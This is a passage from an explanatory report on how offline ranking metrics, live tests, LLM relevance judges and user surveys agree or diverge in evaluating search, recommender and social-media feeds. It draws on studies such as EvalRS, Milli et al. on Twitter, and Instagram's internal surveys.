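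The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because MAP depends on the positions of all the relevant documents, and someone who needs a single document only has to find one. If a query has two relevant documents, a list with them at positions 1 and 2 gets an average precision of 1.0, while a list with them at positions 1 and 20 gets 0.55, even though someone who needs one document finds it at the top of either list.

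A reader commenting on the blog post *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation* (Tunkelang, 2008) objected that Turpin and Scholer's artificial lists scored far above real search systems. The other experiments support this, since the systems that Hersh and colleagues tested scored around 0.3. Turpin and Scholer's results therefore show that improving very good lists does little for a simple task, but not whether going from 0.1 to 0.3 would help.

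People can also make up for a bad ranker by working harder. Smith and Kantor gave 36 people 12 topics to research with either a normal search engine or a degraded one whose results started at rank 300. People who used the degraded engine were just as successful at finding relevant items, but they entered more queries, as people did with Bing's faulty ranker. A study that measures only whether people finish the task would miss this extra effort, and outside a laboratory some people would give up.

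### When users did notice the difference

In 2008, Al-Maskari and colleagues found that users clearly benefited from better rankings. For each of 56 topics, they picked the search engines with the highest and lowest average precision out of three. The resulting "good" and "bad" systems had mean average precision of 0.20 and 0.05. Each of 56 students then spent seven minutes on each of eight topics, four with the good system and four with the bad one.

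| Measure | Bad system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved per topic | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Queries entered per topic | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 4) | 2.0 | 2.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Choosing the best and worst engine separately for each topic makes the gap much larger than the gap between two whole engines, because an engine that does badly on one topic may do well on the next. On the 14 topics with the smallest gaps, the students saved 1.6 documents with the bad system and 2.0 with the good one, and that difference was not significant.

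Al-Maskari and colleagues concluded that people reliably find more when the better system's average precision is over 30% higher and the absolute gap is more than 0.01. By that rule, the two earlier experiments were unlikely to find an effect, because their offline gaps were 17.6% and about 30%. The exact threshold is uncertain because each group contained only 14 topics.

Satisfaction followed the offline score less closely. On the 14 topics with the largest gaps, the students saved 5.0 documents with the good system and 3.2 with the bad one, but their satisfaction scores of 2.35 and 2.21 were not significantly different. People may judge a search against what they expected to find, and someone who never sees the better list can't compare the two.

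Higher offline scores may also help users only in some ranges. Allan and colleagues gave 33 people artificial lists on 45 topics, which scored from 0.50 to 0.98 on a measure similar to MAP. People saved more correct facts as scores rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and from 0.90 to 0.98, but not from 0.80 to 0.90. If that pattern is real, a team could put a lot of work into raising its score from 0.80 to 0.90 without helping users find more correct facts.

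Showing people both lists at once is a more sensitive test. In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, a study that cost just under $60, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) recruited 296 people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Participants saw two lists of ten results side by side, with a description of what the searcher wanted, and chose the list they preferred. The lists came from 19 sets of results that research groups had submitted to TREC, on 30 topics. To keep the test hard, the researchers paired only lists with the same number of relevant results. They also included trap questions in which one list belonged to a different topic, and excluded anyone who got one wrong.

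People tended to prefer the lists that scored better offline. Of the measures tested, nDCG and the related *expected reciprocal rank* matched their choices best. Both give most weight to the first few results, which people read first.

Research on clicks also suggests that direct comparison is more sensitive. Sanderson and colleagues describe experiments by Joachims, who found that people given a worse list still clicked on whatever was at the top. When he merged two rankers' results into one list, people consistently clicked more on the better ranker's results. Much of the disagreement among the search studies therefore probably comes from how they measured users. Measures of task completion miss small differences because people adapt to worse results, which they have no reason to do when choosing between results side by side.

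But the more sensitive test uses a weaker standard of what is good for people. Sanderson's participants judged titles and short extracts and didn't have to open the pages, so they could prefer a page whose title promised more than the page delivered. The task experiments, by contrast, counted an answer or document only if TREC's assessors had accepted it, so they test whether a better score helps people find what the assessors consider relevant. If the assessors misjudged what searchers need, the offline score and the user result would contain the same error.

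These experiments mostly compared existing systems or artificial lists. None tuned a ranker hard against the offline score and then checked whether people still benefited. They therefore support using nDCG to choose between two ordinary rankers, but provide little evidence on whether the agreement would last through years of tuning for nDCG.

### Raters together with live experiments

A search company can collect labels continually and compare them with what users do. Google, for instance, pays people to rate search results against written guidelines and tests ranking changes in live experiments.

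The two methods tend to make different errors. A rater who opens the clickbait bus story can see that it contains no timetable, whereas a live test just records a click. But a rater who sees the query "14 bus" doesn't know which town the searcher lives in, or whether they want a route map or tonight's delays. Sanderson and colleagues ran a pilot in which people who were shown only an ambiguous query couldn't reliably choose the list that would best serve its various meanings. In the main study they therefore told each participant which meaning to consider, but a firm's raters usually have to guess what the searcher meant.

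When the intent is clear, relevance ratings can be a good guide to user satisfaction. Al-Maskari and colleagues cite a study by Huffman and Hochster in which seven people assessed the first three results for 200 queries from a Google log. The more relevant those results were, the more satisfied people were with the search session.

In the long Bing experiment described by Song and colleagues, the raters' score also indicated the correct direction from the start, while sessions per user rose at first and fell only later.

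Ratings lose much of their value as a check if the firm also trains its ranker on them, because the ranker will learn the raters' systematic errors, such as favouring pages that look authoritative. A separate panel with different instructions would help, as long as nobody trains the ranker on its answers.

### Stored clicks favour what the old recommender showed

Recommenders rarely have relevance labels, because only the user knows whether a song or story suits them. Researchers instead hide some of the items each user clicked on, train the recommender on the rest, and see whether it recommends the hidden ones. The simplest score is the *hit rate*, the share of users for whom a hidden item appears in the top few recommendations.

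But people can only click on what they have seen. Suppose the news app's old ranker showed story A to 900 readers and story B to 100 readers, chosen at random, and 10% of each group clicked. The log then contains 90 clicks on A and 10 on B. A new recommender that suggests A to everyone gets nine times as many hits as one that suggests B, although readers liked the two stories equally.

Analysts can correct for this by dividing each story's clicks by the chance that a reader saw it. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. The correction requires a record of those chances, and it doesn't work for stories that the old ranker never showed. It also estimates only what people would have clicked on, so if B is clickbait, its corrected score is still too high.

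*Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Said and Zangerle, 2024) reports on a seminar where 41 researchers and practitioners discussed these problems. In one talk, Jürgen Ziegler said it has long been known that accuracy measures may correlate only weakly with how good people think the recommendations are. He recommended combining data-based and user-based methods to find such discrepancies. Another speaker, Bart Goethals, pointed out that the click-through rate in a live test doesn't always match the provider's main criterion either, which is usually added value such as revenue.

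A convincing study would evaluate the same algorithms with an offline test, a live test and a questionnaire, and check whether all three rank them in the same order. Researchers seldom do even two of these. The records from Booking.com and Kuaishou show that offline gains often fail to appear in live tests, but they don't include users' opinions. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) note in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that surveys or other user studies are the only way to measure what people think of a list of recommendations.

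### What the POPROX team could use from the research

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes academics' attempt to build a working recommender from published results. Their platform, POPROX, has emailed subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press stories since January 2025. They found that most research on news recommenders still uses offline tests of predictive accuracy, while live experiments and user studies are comparatively rare.

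The team had no reading history from its own subscribers, so it trained a published model on a public dataset. The model worked well enough to get started, but it uses only headlines and seems to favour some topics over others. Higley and colleagues think the cause may be an imbalance of topics in the training data. An average accuracy score can hide such a bias, especially if the test data have the same imbalance.

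POPROX subscribers can also rate their interest in each of 14 topics. The team knows of no public dataset that includes such ratings, and few offline accuracy measures test whether a recommender respects them. If a reader changes sport from "very interested" to "not at all interested", a good hit rate on old clicks doesn't show whether tomorrow's email will contain less football. The team relied largely on "taste-testing", or looking at the recommendations themselves, and were not entirely satisfied with it. They suggest adding tests of specific behaviour, much as programmers test that a button works.

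A metric can also limit what gets built, even when nobody is trying to raise it. Higley and colleagues wanted to divide the newsletter into sections, as newspapers do. They hesitated because standard offline scores are designed for a single ranked list, so researchers on the platform would have lost those familiar tools.

Clicks are a particularly poor measure of a newsletter's usefulness, because many subscribers read the headlines and never open a story. The team therefore sends short weekly surveys, but few people answer them. Their account covers one small platform and includes no controlled comparison. It is useful evidence mainly because it shows that people who knew the research well, and wanted to use it, often couldn't tell from offline results which methods would serve their readers.

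### What happened when a competition scored several metrics

One response to the weakness of accuracy scores is to add other offline metrics. EvalRS 2022, a public competition for music recommenders, used this approach. Its 50 teams, with more than 150 participants in total, had to predict songs from the listening histories of about 120,000 users of the music site Last.fm. *E Pluribus Unum* (Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023) reviews the competition.

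The score combined three kinds of test. Accuracy tests measured how often and how high up the right song appeared. Behavioural tests measured the variety of the recommendations and whether wrong answers were at least close, such as a song of the same genre. Fairness tests compared the *miss rate*, the share of cases in which the recommender failed to find the right song, across groups defined by gender, country, listening activity, and the popularity of the track or artist. For each way of grouping,

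fairness score = −(|MR₁ − MR| + |MR₂ − MR| + …)

where MR₁ is the miss rate of the first group and MR is the overall miss rate. The best possible score is zero.

A recommender that never finds the right song for anybody would get that perfect score, because every miss rate would be 100% and all the differences would be zero. The organisers knew that fairness is easier to achieve at low accuracy, so they set a minimum hit rate and gave a total score of zero to any entry below it.

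Many teams then submitted entries only slightly above the minimum. The median hit rate was 0.0175, so the right song appeared in fewer than 2% of cases. Chia and colleagues describe this as unintentional gaming of the leaderboard. The minimum worked like a guardrail in a launch test and, as one would expect, entrants gave up accuracy until they were close to it while gaining points on other parts of the score.

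The weights made this more profitable than the organisers had intended. To put the metrics on a common scale, they measured how far each entry had moved from a baseline towards the best result of the first round:

scaled score = (entry − baseline)/(best − baseline)

Suppose the best first-round entry raised the hit rate by 0.02 but improved a fairness score by only 0.0005. The scaling would then give each gain one full point, so a tiny improvement in fairness would count as much as a large one in accuracy. Something similar happened in the competition, where the scaling made one unit of fairness on the listening-activity test worth about 44 units of hit rate. Among the best entries, gaining one unit of fairness had meant losing only about 8 units of hit rate. Chia and colleagues estimate that this test ended up 14 times as important as the hit rate.

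The winning team combined two kinds of model and added a fairness term to its training objective. One of its models was fairer to less popular songs but did worse on the test of whether wrong answers were close. So the extra metrics changed what people built, and a recommender tuned only for accuracy would probably have lost. But teams still tuned narrowly, for the combined score and its accidental weights. The organisers averaged the results over repeated random samples of the data, which guards against a lucky split but not against a flaw in the metric itself.

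With more metrics, the winner also depends more on how they are weighted. If two entries are equally good overall and the metrics are unrelated, the chance that one of them wins on every metric is 50% with two metrics and 0.4% with nine. In all other cases, the winner depends on the weights. Ziegler called this weighting an unresolved issue in recommender research.

Chia and colleagues propose to convert every metric into units of hit rate before setting any weights. They take the entries that no other entry beats on both hit rate and fairness, fit a line through them, and use it to estimate how much hit rate entries normally lose for a given gain in fairness. The organisers can then decide openly how important fairness should be. They would also update the line as new entries came in, so that teams couldn't aim at a fixed target.

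The proposal should prevent accidental weights like the factor of 14. It is less certain to resist gaming, because Chia and colleagues tested it by rescoring old entries designed for the old formula. They also say that it compares each metric only with the hit rate, so it ignores how the other metrics affect one another. Since no listener rated the songs in EvalRS, we can't tell from either scoring method which recommender people would have preferred.

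### Language models as relevance judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to label how relevant a document is to a query. The main danger arises when a similar model also ranks the documents.

In the earlier feed with 1,000 candidates, a noisy score has errors with the same spread as the true values. If the ranker and the judge are the same model, the ranker picks the item that the judge overrates most. The table adds a ranker whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's, and one whose errors are independent of the judge's and have half the variance.

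| Ranker | Judge's score for its top item | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the judge | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Related model, error correlation 0.5 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| Independent and more accurate model | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The judge gives the best ranker the lowest score, so a team that chose rankers by this judge would see its scores rise from 2.65 to 4.58 while its users got worse results. Using a different model as the judge may not help much, because the weak and strong judges in the rubric experiments made nearly the same kinds of mistakes.

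There is still a good case for automated judges. A test collection has labels only for the documents that somebody looked at, and evaluators usually count the rest as irrelevant, so a new ranker gets no credit for finding excellent but unlabelled documents. A language model can label those documents the same day. It can also cover thousands of queries where a human panel would manage fifty, which would have helped in the early experiments with six topics. Human labels contain errors too, as the trouble with ambiguous queries shows.

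The risk is also much smaller for some comparisons, such as one between two versions of a keyword formula. Neither version is likely to share many of the judge's mistakes, so the errors should mostly cancel. When one of the rankers is a language model or has learned from the judge's labels, a person needs to check the judge's result.

Such a check can need fairly few human labels if it concentrates on the top results, where shared errors do the most harm. Suppose the judge labels 90% of a new ranker's top results as relevant. If people label a random 400 of them and find that 60% are relevant, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the judge clearly overrates the results. People should also label a random sample of the old ranker's top results, since a judge that overrates both rankers equally may still put them in the right order. Like any held-out metric, the human labels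 must stay out of training and tuning.

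## What do surveys of users catch that behavioural metrics miss?

Surveys can show that people dislike some of what they click on, and can reveal experiences that a platform's logs don't record. They work best when the question is about a specific post or something that happened in the past week. They rarely show whether one ranking change has made people happier in general, because such effects are usually too small for a survey to detect.

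In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper on non-engagement signals. Stray's main reason for asking people is that a click is ambiguous, since it doesn't show what the person's experience was after reading the article or watching the video. Likes are ambiguous too. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

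### Who gets asked, and who answers

In an item-level survey, a platform shows a question next to a small random sample of the items people see. Facebook and Instagram have asked whether a post was worth the person's time, and YouTube has asked what people thought of a video. User-level surveys cover a whole session, day or week. Some platforms ask about the last session when the person next opens the app.

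Random sampling matters because a few people produce most of the likes and reports. Suppose a local news app has 10,000 readers. The keenest 100 each like 30 stories a week, and the other 9,900 produce 990 likes between them. The keenest 100 then account for about 75% of all likes, so a ranker that learns from likes mostly learns their tastes. In a random survey, they would be about 1% of the people asked.

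The app also has to decide whether to sample readers or openings. If the keen readers each open 200 stories a week and everyone else opens 10, the keen readers account for 17% of all openings, so they will get 17% of the questions if the app samples openings at random. That works for measuring how good the average opening is, but the app should sample readers to find out how the average reader feels.

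A survey of a random sample of users is harder to game than a report button, because nobody can volunteer for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that some Twitter users reported posts and accounts to help their own account or cause. Most such controls also get little use, by only 1% or 2% of users according to Stray. He says the small X that removes a post from a Facebook or Instagram feed is an exception, because people use it more than other controls and their use of it agrees well with what they say when asked.

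Even if the news app picks 10,000 people at random and asks whether they were glad they opened a story, the answers may not be a random sample, because people decide whether to reply.

| Readers | Asked | Answered | Glad, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4,000 | 400 | 80% |
| Occasional | 6,000 | 120 | 50% |

Of the 520 people who answered, 380 (73%) were glad. But daily readers gave 77% of the answers and were only 40% of the people asked. To correct for this, analysts weight each answer by the number of people it represents, which is 10 for a daily reader and 50 for an occasional one. Weighting lowers the estimate to 62%. It also makes the estimate noisier, so the 520 weighted answers are only about as informative as 294 equally weighted ones.

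Weighting corrects only for differences that analysts know about. If the occasional readers who responded are happier with the app than those who didn't, 62% is still too high. When few people reply, analysts can rule out almost nothing from the data alone. If 5% reply and a fifth of those are unhappy, the true share of unhappy people could be anything from 1% to 96%. The extremes are implausible, but analysts can exclude them only by assumption.

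The academic newsletter POPROX shows how hard it is to get survey answers even from people who have agreed to take part in research. Higley and colleagues keep each weekly survey short by rotating the topics over five weeks. Four weeks cover readers' perceptions, experience and needs, and the fifth covers personal characteristics. Each concept is measured with a single question from an established scale. Subscribers still showed "very low engagement" with the surveys, and the team is considering rewards for answering.

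A low response rate is less of a problem in an A/B test. Respondents may be unrepresentative, but if the same kinds of people answer in both groups, the difference between the groups still estimates the effect on people like them. The comparison fails when the ranking changes who answers. For example, a feed that drives annoyed readers away before the survey arrives can appear to have raised satisfaction.

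### How wording changes the answers

Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that asking people whether a post angered them often gave quite different results from asking whether it would anger others. Researchers have long used the second, indirect question because people tend to give flattering answers about themselves. Someone may not want to admit that a silly post upset them, but will readily say it would upset others. However, the indirect question measures people's beliefs about others, which can be wrong.

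Participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because people consider both decent and excellent posts "worth your time". YouTube addressed this by offering mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This scale separates good videos from excellent ones, but it has only one option for everything from mildly disappointing videos to harmful ones.

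Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also try different survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Facebook may well have been right to demote those posts, but if the former employees are correct, the survey was not independent evidence that users wanted them demoted.

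These problems are worst when estimating a level, such as the share of users who are satisfied. But if a question makes everyone's answer half a point too high, the difference between two randomly assigned groups stays the same. Firms therefore learn more from keeping the wording fixed and comparing groups than from quoting a satisfaction rate.

### What Twitter users thought of their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most detailed comparisons of an engagement-based ranking with what users say they want. The researchers did not need Twitter's cooperation, and they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

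In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements, shuffled the two sets together, and asked the participant about each tweet.

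The researchers asked participants about the emotions the tweet's author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a participant considered the tweet political, the researchers also asked about its political leaning, whether it expressed hostility towards a political group, and how it made the participant feel about their own side (the in-group) and the other side (the out-group).

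The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would make the average tweet from the algorithm angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
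| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of the in-group | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All of these effects remained statistically significant after Milli and colleagues corrected for testing 26 outcomes. The algorithm also increased expressions of sadness (by 0.22) and anxiety (by 0.23). Readers themselves felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, and a little more happiness (0.12). The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back.

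The last two rows are the most relevant to over-optimisation. Over all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but they liked its political choices less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm comes out ahead much more clearly on behavioural metrics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Those logs don't reveal users' preference for different political tweets.

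The comparison also controls for which accounts users choose to follow, which earlier studies often failed to do. Angry tweets might get more engagement simply because people follow angry accounts, but the chronological tweets also came from followed accounts. The control is imperfect because people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

There are other reasons for caution. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling, and may be tiring. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). The readers' own politics could have affected their judgements of a tweet's tone, although using labels from the language model GPT-4 instead gave similar results. The study measures the effect of single tweets at one point in time. Milli and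 colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other party.

The researchers did not vary how hard Twitter optimised for engagement. Their results show that engagement and stated preference diverge on political tweets, but not at what point extra optimisation started to make the timeline worse.

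### Ranking tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want it. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

Compared with the engagement timeline, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. The two timelines also didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

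So a platform that ranks by stated preference may show people more of what they already agree with. The timeline worked if the goal is only to give people what they ask for, but this effect is a problem if the goal also includes readers' knowledge of other views or relations between political groups.

This effect may not occur with every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook in which ranking by engagement raised people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference lowered it. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by choice, and not just by a reflex that shows up in engagement data.

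The size of the problem on a real platform is uncertain. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. Readers might welcome polite tweets from political opponents, but few may have been available. When the researchers made a small change to the method, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the out-group, the timeline contained far less hostility and did not raise exposure to the reader's own side.

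A platform would also have to rely on a survey-prediction model for most people's answers.

### Instagram's surveys and its counts of rule-breaking posts

Surveys can also reveal harms that a platform's definitions leave out. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of how often people view content that breaks its rules. It has also surveyed users about bad experiences, and the two sets of figures look very different.

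Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe a survey called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"). Meta used it on Facebook and Instagram to track the share of users who reported bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. Instagram later added a survey called BEEF. In a slide deck that became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) said that TRIPS focused on experiences that broke its policies, and that BEEF also covered other causes of bad experiences, drawn from all its user feedback channels. Instagram collected the answers in the deck between 27 June and 8 July 2021.

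Most of what the public knows about the BEEF survey's results comes through Arturo Bejar. He told a US Senate subcommittee that he had led Facebook's work on keeping users safe from 2009 to 2015 (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, and in February 2026 he testified at a trial in New Mexico. The survey found that 16.3% of users had seen nudity or sexual activity on Instagram in a single week, according to Newsmax's *Ex-Meta Exec* (2026), which relayed a *New York Post* report. Meta's public report put such content at 0.02% to 0.03% of views. Bejar called Meta's statistics misleading.

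The two figures can both be right, because one is a share of people and the other a share of views. Suppose 0.025% of views contain nudity, or one in 4,000, and that these views fall on users at random. Someone who sees n posts in a week has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ

of seeing at least one. For 700 posts, or 100 a day, that comes to 16.1%. So a user base that scrolls through about 100 posts a day would produce both numbers without any miscounting. The real match can't be that neat, because some people see far more nudity than others. If the same number of views is concentrated on fewer people, the share of people who see any is lower.

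The survey also covers things the count leaves out. Instagram chief Adam Mosseri said in a deposition that most sexually explicit images came through private messages, which Meta is reluctant to read for privacy reasons. A message can also be unwelcome without breaking a rule. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that sending vulgar sexual messages to children did not necessarily violate Instagram's rules.

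Bullying is a clearer example of the difference in definitions. At the Senate hearing recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal contrasted Meta's statement that bullying and harassment made up 0.08% of content with a finding that 11% of users aged 13 to 15 faced bullying every week. Bejar described a question that covered being threatened, insulted or disrespected, as well as whether anyone had "excluded you or left you out". A teenager whose friends leave her out of a group chat has had a bad experience, but Meta has no post to count.

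Most of the apparent inconsistencies in the figures quoted from the survey have simple explanations. Bejar told the senators that one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, and The Record gives the same figure, rounded to 13%, for users under 16. Blumenthal's figure for young teenagers was higher, at over a quarter, because it covered advances received "at some point" rather than in the past week, as Senator Josh Hawley made clear. The Record printed the sample size as "238,00", presumably meaning 238,000, and it expands BEEF as "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback", whereas the slide deck has "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework".

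The Straits Times' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram*, a Reuters report, describes a court filing, made public in February 2026, that includes part of Mosseri's deposition. In a survey, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images that they didn't want to see, and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the survey took place in 2021. The figures that emerged in 2023 and 2026 seem to come largely from this one survey, so they shouldn't count as several independent findings. They also don't describe Instagram as it is now.

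Meta disputes what people infer from the survey. Its spokesman said the figure on explicit images came from what people reported experiencing, not from a review of posts. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". On its public report, Meta said its policies must be precise so that it can enforce them accurately and consistently at scale. It also rejected Bejar's claim that safety had declined between his two periods at the company. It said its research had informed new protections, such as teen accounts that are private by default.

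Mosseri's objection is strongest for rare experiences. If 1% of people have had an experience in the period the survey asks about, and 2% of everyone else say yes by mistake, perhaps because it happened three weeks ago, the survey result will be 3%. The same error rate would matter much less for nudity, where the true figure would be 14.6% instead of the reported 16.3%. Such errors are unlikely to account for the main results.

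Meta's point about precision is also reasonable, since a reviewer can't remove every post that makes somebody uncomfortable. But that justifies using the count for enforcement, not as the goal. Bejar testified that he and his colleagues had tried to set goals based on teenagers' experiences, and that the company preferred to focus on enforcing its own policies. If he is right, Meta used rule-breaking content as a proxy for harm. A team can improve that proxy by removing more posts that narrowly break the rules, while unwelcome messages that narrowly comply continue.

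The dispute was still in court in August 2026, when Mosseri defended Instagram's safety record at a trial brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that he objected to a lawyer's focus on how few young users had adopted a feature that encourages them to take breaks. ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026) reports that Bejar told jurors the same month that the company avoided asking about children under 13. If so, some of the youngest users may have given a false age, and a survey that sorts people by stated age would count them as older.

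These percentages can't show whether the ranking algorithm caused the experiences, many of which came through messages. That takes an experiment. In 2020, Instagram compared users who had received its recent product changes with a holdout group that had not. Users with the changes were just as likely to report bullying, but the bullying they reported was less severe. A count of rule-breaking posts would probably have missed this improvement.

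### How small an effect a survey can detect

A survey can compare two versions of a feed only if enough people answer. Suppose analysts want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. The effect, d, is in standard deviations. They then need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 16/d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 2 from the fact that both groups' averages contain noise. An effect of 0.05 needs 6,400 people per group. An effect of 0.01, which is five times smaller, needs 25 times as many, or 160,000. If only 5% of people reply, the platform has to ask 128,000 people per group to detect the larger effect and 3.2 million to detect the smaller.

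The workshop found that even large ranking changes usually move broad attitudes such as well-being by less than 0.05, so most platforms can't expect a satisfaction survey to guide ordinary launches. In a leaked document from 2020, Facebook's staff likewise described measures of sentiment, such as whether people think Facebook cares about them, as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

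An effect below 0.05 standard deviations can still matter. If people rate their lives out of ten and the standard deviation is 2, an effect of 0.05 changes the average by 0.1 points. That could mean everyone feels very slightly worse, or one person in ten drops by a full point.

Harm to a minority of users is particularly hard to detect. If a change lowers well-being by 0.05 standard deviations among a tenth of users and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect across all users is 0.005 standard deviations, which takes 640,000 answers per group to detect. A firm that already suspects who is at risk, such as teenagers with eating disorders, can survey only them and needs 6,400 answers per group.

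Firms can also ask narrower questions. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works", because it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but struggled to improve general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no detectable effect on well-being. Surveys about common experiences need only a manageable number of answers. If 16.3% of users report seeing nudity in a week, about 8,000 answers per group are enough to detect a fall of one tenth in that share.

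Having the same people judge both versions also reduces the number of participants needed. By the formula, Milli and colleagues would have needed about 4,400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 if each person had given a single answer. They detected one with 806 people because everyone rated about ten tweets from each timeline, so differences between generous and harsh raters cancelled out. This method can't measure a feed's effect on well-being, because nobody can live through the same month with two different feeds.

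### Using surveys to check whether engagement can be trusted

A firm with too few survey answers to judge every launch can still use them to decide how far to rely on its behavioural data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) propose this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which assumes a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do.

Kleinberg and colleagues use the analogy of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may think the guest wants more, when the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the reflective side still wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p, the item triggers the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item whatever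 the reflective side wants. They call p the content's "moreishness".

An item is worth v on average while the reflective side still wants it and nothing afterwards, and each item takes up time worth W elsewhere. Average session length and the average net value of a session are then

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | Items wanted | Items consumed | Net value |
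|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.85) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the middle versions lengthen sessions from 10 items to 14, so an A/B test on session length would rate them equally, even though one makes the user better off and the other destroys most of the value. In the last row, a visit would have a net value of −0.67. The user's reflective side foresees this and stays away, so engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero, which is often how the extremal form of Goodhart's law looks from outside.

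Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how happy they are with the time they just spent on the platform, and comparing their answers with engagement. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If the two rise together, it can keep ranking on behavioural data, which is far more plentiful than survey answers.

A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year would need 128 million survey answers to detect effects of 0.05 in all of them, but only 640,000 to survey users in 50 varied tests. The estimated effect in any one test would be noisy, but the platform only needs the general pattern across tests. The answers remain a held-out metric as long as nobody trains the ranker on them or uses them to choose launches.

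The platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with the time they do spend. In the moreish version of the feed, people want 10 items and consume 14, and the platform can infer from the 4 unwanted items that p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making regret the target, because people who never open the app have no regret, and because the best feed for users may involve some regret if the more moreish items are also more enjoyable.

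They also suggest checking whether people are happier after longer sessions, but this can mislead. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, their formula gives sessions of 20 items a higher average value than sessions of 10, because people who stay that long are often still interested. A platform might conclude that its feed was healthy even though the moreish items had cut the average value of a session from 5 to 1. Comparing satisfaction between randomly assigned groups avoids this mistake.

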